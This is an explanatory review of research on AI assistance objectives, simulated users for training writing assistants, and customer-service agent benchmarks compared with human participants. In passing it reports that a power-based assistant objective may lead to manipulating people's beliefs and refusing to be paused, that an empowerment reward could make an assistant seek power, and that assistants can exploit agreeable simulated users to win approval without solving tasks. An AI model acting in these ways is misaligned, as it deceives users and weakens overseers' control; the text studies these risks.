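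This method needs a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. Clones trained on the recordings predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, finishing 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people finished 95%. Models that maximised the reward built faster than people but predicted their actions badly. A clone that also searched ahead for good moves was the best compromise, finishing 91% of a house. Assistants trained with this kind of clone generally did best even when paired with the other models.

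The assistant cut the number of building actions this simulated builder needed from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues also built an assistant that works like autocomplete, acting only when it is confident of the person's next action. The coding assistant learned to do something similar, but in Minecraft this approach saved only five actions. Finishing predictable steps may help more in programming, where much of the text is routine.

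In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant fine-tuned to imitate the experienced helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). Several participants were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others of the same kind.

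The gain in simulation therefore carried over to people, though not necessarily in size. But the assistant was tested on houses from the same collection as the ones it trained on. Someone who wanted to build a bridge might do as badly as the simulated person in Du and colleagues' grid whose goal was missing from the list. An assistant rewarded for empowerment doesn't need a list of goals, but its reward also doesn't favor a house over a heap of blocks.

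### Options the person does not want

Achieving a goal often closes off other options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant should not discourage them from having the child for that reason. The same problem arose in the lunar lander game when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight. The copilot hovered and kept the player from landing, because a lander in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

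Effective empowerment helps somewhat, because it measures influence under the person's actual behaviour and ignores options they never use. Adding a reward for the task also helps, as in Lunar Lander, but this requires knowing what the task is.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, change what is counted. For every goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the chance that they would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Then

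power = log Σ C(g)²

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Ignoring delay, a person who can choose either of two goals with certainty has a power of log 2 = 1 bit. Now suppose the person can only choose between two coin tosses, one between goals 1 and 2 and the other between goals 3 and 4. They can reach each goal with a probability of 0.5, so the squares add up to 1 and the power is 0. Mutual information gives 1 bit in both cases. The new measure still counts goals that nobody wants. Heitzig and Potham assume, as a working hypothesis, that an assistant can be useful without knowing people's actual goals, and they leave experiments to a companion paper.

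### Whose options count

Helping one person gain influence can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant in 400 small grids. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's training objective and abilities, the bystander ended up with less influence than it had with an assistant that acted randomly. Some assistants stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

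Both extremes, 96% for goal inference and 27% for empowerment, came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment assistant already allowed for them in its estimates.

An assistant can instead maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 grids where helping only the user had harmed the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. A plain sum also treats 3 bits for one person and 1 for the other as no worse than 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham propose

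group power = −log Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

With ξ = 1, the unequal split scores 0.68 and the equal one scores 1, so the assistant has a reason to help the weaker person first. An earlier paper on this approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. It calls for tests with real people.

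The sum must also exclude the assistant's own influence. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses an AI agent's empowerment to measure its capability, but Ellis and colleagues warn that using it as a training reward would produce an assistant that seeks power for itself.

### Influence and unpredictability

Randomness doesn't raise mutual information, as the slippery floor example showed, but it can raise the estimates that take less computation. Du and colleagues' estimate measures only how varied the outcomes are. If gusts of wind pushed the lander around in one part of the sky, that part would score highly even though the pilot had less control there. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate assumes equal noise everywhere.

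Ellis and colleagues' estimate has a related weakness, because entropy is only an upper limit on influence. A programmer might call a variable `total`, `result` or `answer`. The choice is hard to predict and changes the text, so the method treats it like a choice between two algorithms, even though it doesn't affect what the program does.

In the study, this mistake does little harm because the assistant just stops a little early and the programmer types a name. The assistant also cannot raise the estimate by making the code less predictable, because the method computes the estimate from finished programs before training starts. If reinforcement learning used the same estimate as a reward, an assistant could increase its reward by leaving the program in a confusing state where almost anything might come next.

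## Writing assistants trained with simulated users

The coding assistant in the previous section learned where to stop from finished programs, so its training didn't require a user. A writing assistant is harder to train that way because people often work out what they want as the document develops. The assistant has to learn to ask questions, make suggestions and revise over several exchanges, so developers have it practise with a simulated user (*simulator* for short).

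### Good replies that make poor conversations

Training for chat assistants usually rewards one reply at a time. A person or an AI model compares two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. A complete answer tends to be preferred to a clarifying question, because the question hasn't helped the person yet. The assistant therefore learns to guess what people mean instead of asking.

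*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows how a wrong guess about what a user wants can lead to a faulty program. In one test conversation, a simulated user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary assistant writes one immediately, but its program also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The user objects, and the final program is still wrong. The researchers' assistant first asks which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, and its program passes every test.

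The researchers also scored the two opening replies in isolation, using two rewards that would not have taught an assistant to ask questions first. An AI judge of helpfulness scored the immediate program higher, which looked more complete. A reward for solving the task gave both replies zero, because one contained a wrong program and the other contained none.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

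CollabLLM, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, estimates what a reply is worth later in the conversation:

value of a reply = E[ R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation) ]

R = match with the user's goal + engagement − min(λ × tokens, 1)

The match with the goal is measured by similarity to a target article for documents and by whether the tests pass for programs. An AI judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. The last term penalizes length by at most 1. With λ = 0.0001, the value used for documents, a 2,000-token conversation loses 0.2.

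Training with this reward works as follows:

1. A language model writes several possible replies to the user's latest message.
2. After each reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for up to two more exchanges. They do this three times, because the continuation can differ.
3. The program computes R for each continuation and averages the results.
4. The assistant learns to prefer the replies with higher averages.

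The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model prompted to role-play a person who starts with vague requests, mentions preferences and occasionally makes mistakes. In the document task, it also has access to the target article, which indicates what would satisfy the user.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and compared it with the same model before training. They also tried the untrained model with written instructions to ask questions. In simulated conversations about documents, the best-trained version for engagement did as follows:

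| | Untrained | Untrained, told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Engagement (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Tokens the assistant wrote per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

Putting these averages into the formula for R gives a rough idea of what the training rewarded. Compared with the untrained model, the trained model gains about 0.05 in R from greater similarity, another 0.05 from shorter conversations, and 0.46 from higher engagement. The judge's instructions define high engagement partly as asking all the relevant questions, so the training comes close to rewarding questions directly.

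Such an assistant may ask for clarification too often. Wu and colleagues gave the version trained on programming a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Two hundred and one writers

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. They rated the conversation every three exchanges and the finished document at the end, on scales from 1 to 10.

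With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people gave their document one of the highest ratings (9 to 10), compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. The paper's summary reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, which matches this gap in percentage points. The percentages imply groups of about 60 people, so the gap has a margin of error of about 18 points and is of borderline statistical significance.

People also spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the model told to ask questions. Since everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, part of the time saved probably came from faster exchanges. Ratings of the untrained model fell as conversations went on, while ratings of the other two rose. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said that the model told to ask questions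 kept repeating them, and even CollabLLM sometimes asked for information it already had.

Participants gave all of these ratings, including those for document quality. No outside readers compared the documents, so the study has no team score in the sense used here. It also compares the whole method with an untrained model, so the benefit could come from the simulated user, the reward or the choice of training tasks. A simulated user that behaved more like a person might have produced a better assistant.

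### Why role-playing models are easy partners

A language model told to act like a person is probably not a demanding enough partner. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes a simulated student who understands any explanation at once and sometimes corrects the teacher, a simulated patient who volunteers every symptom in its instructions, and a simulated shopper who accepts the first reasonable coffee machine. A tutor trained with that student never has to find a good explanation, because a bad one works just as well. Telling the model to be stubborn doesn't solve the problem, since real shoppers have reasons for turning a machine down, such as not wanting to scrub it every week.

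These habits come partly from the training that makes a model a good assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants make worse simulated users. They trained a model on the user's side of real conversations instead. When GPT-4o worked on programming and maths problems with this more realistic simulated user, its success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Models playing the user can also agree with an assistant's mistakes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) reports that an assistant in training can exploit this to win approval without solving the task.

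### An experiment that changes only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of partner matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same judges and the same learning method, and changed only the simulated user. They made four simulators from a single larger model, Qwen2.5-14B:

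- **The basic role-player** receives a summary of what the user wants and instructions adapted from CollabLLM. It writes every message itself.
- **The role-player with real openings** works the same way, except that each conversation starts with a message from a real person.
- **The role-player with personas** also starts from real messages and follows one of several descriptions, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
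- **The fine-tuned simulator** starts from real messages too, but it has had further training on what people wrote to ChatGPT.

The messages come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. After filtering, about 269,000 conversations remained for training. The simulator is a behavioural clone of WildChat users, trained to predict only their side of each conversation. It also learns when users end a conversation, which the role-players almost never do.

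Training the assistant then takes four steps:

1. The simulator receives the user's goal, which the assistant cannot see.
2. The two exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach five exchanges.
3. Two AI judges read the conversation and the goal, and each gives a score from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. The average is the reward.
4. The assistant has five such conversations from each starting point. Training makes its replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely and its replies in the lower-scoring ones less likely.

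If five conversations score 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, for example, the average is 7.4, so training shifts the assistant towards its behaviour in the last two. Comparing conversations within a group keeps the assistant from earning reward just because a request is easy. All five conversations also use the same persona, so the assistant doesn't lose reward just because the simulated user is impatient.

One training run used roughly 100,000 conversations. The researchers later paid people $10 each for a session built around one conversation of similar length. At that price, a run with people would cost about $1 million.

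### Twenty points from the judges and no clear gain with people

Training with the basic role-player appeared to work very well when the assistant was talking to that same role-player. The judges' average score, converted to a 100-point scale, rose from 68.5 to 88.5.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific for writing tasks like those in the CollabLLM study. Each participant worked with two unnamed assistants at once. After every message, the participant saw the two replies side by side in random positions, picked one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, for at least five exchanges. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices.

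| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Ties count as half a win. The 20-point rise in the proxy had no detectable effect on people's choices, although the study could have missed a small one. The fine-tuned simulator produced a real but modest improvement, and people still preferred the untrained assistant in about 42 of every 100 comparisons.

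People who preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator often called its writing personal and natural. The assistant tended to lose when people wanted something short, perhaps because the reward did not penalise length.

The side-by-side design compares individual replies more directly than it compares whole conversations. Both assistants continue from the same history, so if one asks a useful question, the other also benefits from the answer. The ratings could therefore understate the value of a skill that helps only later in the conversation. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person one assistant, but they then had to compare ratings from different people, who may use the scale differently.

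The two studies are compatible, even though only one found a benefit from role-playing users. Wu and colleagues started with a larger assistant, included document writing in their training, and also rewarded engagement and penalized length. Suh and colleagues used general conversations and rewarded only helpfulness. The later experiment shows that training with a basic role-player can fail, and that replacing the role-player can help when everything else stays the same.

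### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

When tested with the basic role-player, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7, yet people clearly preferred the second assistant. Testing only with the simulator used to train the first assistant would have missed this difference, so Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator. They also added a fifth simulator, which they had fine-tuned on separate, mostly newer conversations and had not used to train any assistant.

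| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
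| New fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulators yield higher scores than others. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scores 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator in the top row and 9.8 points lower in the bottom row.

The training partner hides the weakness because it leads the assistant back to the situations it practised. A cooperative role-player answers every question and follows every suggestion, so the assistant can score well without being able to recover from a confusing message or a withheld detail. A less cooperative partner creates those situations. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with real openings fell further behind at each exchange, while with its own training partner the gap stayed about the same. Carroll and colleagues kept a second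 clone for testing in Overcooked because the training partner can hide such weaknesses.

Gains measured with an unfamiliar simulator may still not carry over to people. Even with the new fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 11.9 points more than the untrained one, but people showed no clear preference between the two. One likely reason is that the judges in the table are the same two models that supplied the training reward. Changing the simulated user can reveal habits that work only with one partner, but not habits that only raise those models' scores.

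The human result is not precise enough to settle this. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained 21.7 points in the bottom row and won 58.1% of people's choices. If preferences grew in proportion to the score, a gain of 11.9 points would mean a win rate of about 54%, which is just inside the confidence interval for the other assistant.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) found the same kind of over-fitting in AI agents that use software tools. The experiments varied how randomly the simulator chose its words. Agents trained with the most predictable simulator earned higher rewards and earned them faster, but their competence at the tasks declined. A fast-rising reward can therefore be a sign that the simulator is too easy.

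Greater variety is one remedy, as it was in Fictitious Co-Play. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant with a population of simulators that kept learning alongside it. This raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 14% compared with training against one fixed simulator. A simpler method, which has the simulator write several possible responses and then picks among them, gained up to 9%. Their study with people found a similar improvement. Some variety can therefore come from the training method itself, although personas did not make up for the lack of real messages in the experiment by Suh and colleagues.

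### Larger simulators and single replies to real people

Testing every assistant with people would have been expensive, so Suh and colleagues made their other comparisons on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes only the last reply in each, and three AI judges not used in training check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training raised that share to 53.6% with the basic role-player, 56.6% with real openings, 57.7% with personas and 61.5% with the fine-tuned simulator.

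The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points. In maths and programming there was no significant difference. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, so the result depends more on whether the assistant can find it than on how it deals with the user.

Suh and colleagues found that using a more capable model to role-play the personas did not significantly improve the trained assistants. Assistants trained with the original 14-billion-parameter model met 57.7% of the requirements, compared with 57.5% for a newer model of the same size and 59.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Making the fine-tuned simulator larger did help. Assistants trained with its 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. Nearly all of that gain came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion parameters, since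 the assistants trained with the two smaller versions did about equally well when compared directly.

The researchers suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the same human messages. In support of this, the fine-tuned model's *perplexity* on real users' messages (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) fell from 4.85 for the smallest version to 4.01 for the largest.

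Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write the next reply at various points in real conversations. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with a role-player and roughly tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench favours this assistant because the test has the same form as its training. But in full conversations with the five simulators, it also did about as well as or better than the assistant trained with personas. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat it there by 0.9 to 2.2 points. If the only available simulated user is a role-player, training on single replies in real conversations may be the better choice.

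### What it costs to judge a simulator by its assistant

Suh and colleagues propose judging a simulator by how well people get on with an assistant trained with it. This measures what developers ultimately care about, but it is slow and expensive. Each training run took about three days on eight graphics processors, or roughly 600 processor-hours, and all the runs together took about 11,000 processor-hours. Comparing just three assistants cost $2,830 in participants' pay. Each additional simulator requires another training run and more participants.

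The researchers found that only some quick measures of how human a simulator sounds tracked the quality of the assistants trained with it. Similarity in meaning to real users' messages tracked it fairly well, while average word length and capitalisation did not.

People tested only the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator, and only on writing in English. The findings on personas, larger simulators and single replies rest on AI judges. The researchers trained one assistant per simulator at each size, so a lucky run could have affected a close comparison. But when they repeated the main experiment with an even smaller assistant (1.5 billion parameters), the simulators ranked in the same order.

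Both assistants are very small by the standards of late 2026. A much stronger assistant might already cope with vague or impatient users, so training with a realistic simulator might help it less. It might also be better at finding a simulator's weaknesses. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on how people responded to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. As an assistant changes during training, it may start writing replies unlike any in that data, and the simulator's reactions to them would be guesses. Suh and colleagues suggest simulating short continuations of real conversations, or regularly collecting new conversations with people and retraining the simulator.

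Later work still relies on simulated tests. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) introduces a nine-billion-parameter user simulator, trained first on human conversations and then to show 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with it did better with all nine unfamiliar test users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. The test users were also language models, so the result shows that the agents had not over-fitted to one simulator, but does not show how much people would benefit.

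### Simulated users that supply the reward

The AI judges account for much of the computing cost, and they score a conversation as outside readers. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, had the simulated user give the rating itself. Before each new message, their simulator writes a hidden note with its thoughts about the assistant's last reply and a score from 1 to 5. The assistant never sees the note. Training maximises

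reward = average of the simulated user's ratings over the conversation

Real users did not write such notes, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, read the conversations in WildChat and infer what each user had probably thought, given what they typed next. The simulator learned to produce both these inferred notes and the users' real messages.

They trained an assistant of 1.5 billion parameters with different combinations of simulator and reward, then tested it on WildBench:

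| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | none | 28.8% |
| Role-player | AI judge | 39.8% |
| Role-player | its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | AI judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned on messages and notes | AI judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned on messages and notes | its own ratings | 41.4% |

Dropping the judge cut computation by 55% without lowering the score. The choice of simulator made little difference here. With an AI judge, the simulator fine-tuned on messages beat the role-player by 0.8 points. The gap was 5.1 points in the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, which used an assistant of the same size. The newer experiment used smaller simulators and had at most three exchanges per conversation instead of five. Either difference could have reduced the advantage of a realistic simulator.

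People did not test the trained assistants. The only human ratings came from 909 existing conversations, which the participants had rated themselves. Naous and colleagues had their simulators rate the same conversations. For the simulator used in training, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a role-player of the same size. In conversations about writing documents, the training simulator's correlation was only 0.27, so an assistant could raise the simulator's ratings considerably in ways that people would not notice or would dislike.

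Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the WildBench replies and also wrote the notes from which the simulator learned to rate, so the WildBench scores are not an independent check on this. If Gemini scores some feature of a reply too highly, the simulator may have learned to reward that feature, which would then raise the WildBench scores too.

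## Customer service: simulated users compared with 451 people

Some AI agents can cancel orders and rebook flights, and their mistakes cost money. Developers mostly test these agents with simulated customers. Simulated users that work poorly for training an AI may still work well for testing one, so the results for writing assistants don't show how far to trust these tests. Two research groups checked by having real people play the customer.

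### One customer and one right outcome

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent has a policy document and software tools for reading and changing the company's database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program checks the result.

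In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her instructions say that she will choose whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The agent should therefore return the bottle, refund her credit card, and mention both $54.04 and $41.64. The reward is

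r = r(database) × r(information)

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts. Each factor is otherwise 0. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still gets a reward of 1.

This check requires every task to have exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous instructions. As a result, the simulated customers are unusually clear about what they want and never change their minds.

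They also measured reliability, since a company needs an agent that succeeds every time. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six passes in eight attempts, the estimate for two attempts is 15/28, or 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its estimate for eight successes in a row was only about 25%.

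Later tests also used simulated customers instead of people. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor to τ-bench that adds telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools to use. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers conversations that span several kinds of service.

### An index of resemblance

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, making 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Afterwards, participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated qualities such as its efficiency and how human it seemed. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

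Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- **Communication style** covers features such as message length and politeness.
- **Information** covers how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- **Clarification** covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- **Reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- **Outcomes** compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, average the gaps in success rate across them (weighted by the number of tasks), and subtract the result from 100.
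- **Ratings** compares the simulator's questionnaire answers with people's answers about the same conversations.

The first four scores average many small comparisons. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 = 47.6.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators:

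(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
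| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sounded much less like a person than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, but its outcomes score equalled the human score. Someone who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed might reasonably choose it over the simulator with the highest index.

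The index gives equal weight to things that differ greatly in how much they affect an agent's job. One of the eight style features is how often a message contains a dash. In a smaller test, GPT-5-mini used dashes in 59% of its messages and people in 1.7%. If GPT-5-mini matched the human rate, its index would rise by about two points, but the agent's job would be no harder or easier.

More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, far below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, although newer GPT models tended to score higher. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test for five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, their ranking stayed largely the same.

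### Too polite, too forthcoming and too patient

The differences in behaviour are easy to see in GPT-4o's messages:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of plan | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the human one.

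In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The person bluntly told it so more than once. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised and then asked the agent to add three bags to the reservation, even though it didn't match the trip in GPT-4o's instructions. The figures for reactions are less certain than such examples suggest, because Zhou and colleagues searched all of the customer's messages for telltale words, not only those sent after a mistake.

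The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues call the simulated test an "easy mode". Although 77.8% is the highest of many results, a 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance in 495 conversations.

Part of the gap may come from how people played their part, though. A participant with a page of instructions about someone else's order can misread it, whereas real customers know what they bought. But the true gap could also be larger, because the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had made a reasonable effort, and a company can't screen out its careless customers.

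Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

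### The database check and the customer's verdict

People were about as likely to judge a conversation successful when it failed the automatic check (70.6%) as when it passed (67%). They judged the other 33% of passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality also barely differed between conversations that failed and those that passed.

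This doesn't show that the check is usually wrong. Participants couldn't see the database, so they could be satisfied even if the agent had refunded the wrong card. When policy forbids a request, the agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, but the customer doesn't get what they asked for. Of the conversations in which people said that policy had blocked their request, 81% passed. Such refusals may account for some of the 33%. Other audits have also found faults in τ-bench's tasks and rewards.

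The database check is similar to a team score, and the survey is similar to a teamwork rating. Scores and ratings were only loosely related in Hanabi too. A company presumably cares about both the check and the survey, but training an agent only on the check would not reward it for explaining a refusal well or for avoiding asking the same question twice.

Simulated ratings are a poor replacement for the survey. In a closer look at GPT-5.1, Zhou and colleagues found that it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. It slightly underestimated how often people felt the task was complete. Using these ratings as rewards would do little to train an agent to sound less robotic, because GPT-5.1 already rates it as natural.

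### Four countries and two dialects

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. Most groups had about 40 participants, who each attempted four tasks.

The agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. This gap is much smaller than the largest one in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

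Some of the error at the extremes is probably a statistical artefact. The researchers used the same five simulated runs to grade each task's difficulty and to measure its simulated success rate. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). Five new runs of such a task with the same simulator would, on average, give a higher success rate.

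The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the lower figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

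A test with one standard simulated customer would not reveal this gap. The simulated customer also predicts success less accurately for some groups, with an average error of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for the second group by 4.9 points but increased it for the first by 2.4. Giving it an Indian name and city improved the match with Indian participants, but the same treatment worsened the match with Kenyan participants.

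The agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

Simulated and human conversations had similar numbers of turns and database actions, and the customer's messages had a similar average length. The average lengths can be similar even if the simulator rarely sends the very short replies that Zhou and colleagues counted.

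The causes of failure differed more. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with humans and the agent alone for 24.5%. For simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might overlook the need to catch customers' misunderstandings.

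### Ranking several assistants

Inflated success rates would do little harm if a developer only wanted to choose between agents and the simulator raised every agent's rate equally. The main comparisons in both customer-service studies used a single agent, so they can't show whether it does. Evidence about rankings of agents comes from other kinds of conversation.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models and rank them. They then gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it repeat the experiment in that person's place. Across all participants, the simulated strength of preference for each model had a correlation of 0.98 with the human result, and the models came out in the same order. A high correlation is weaker evidence with only four models, but a developer who relied on the simulation would have chosen the model that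 people preferred.

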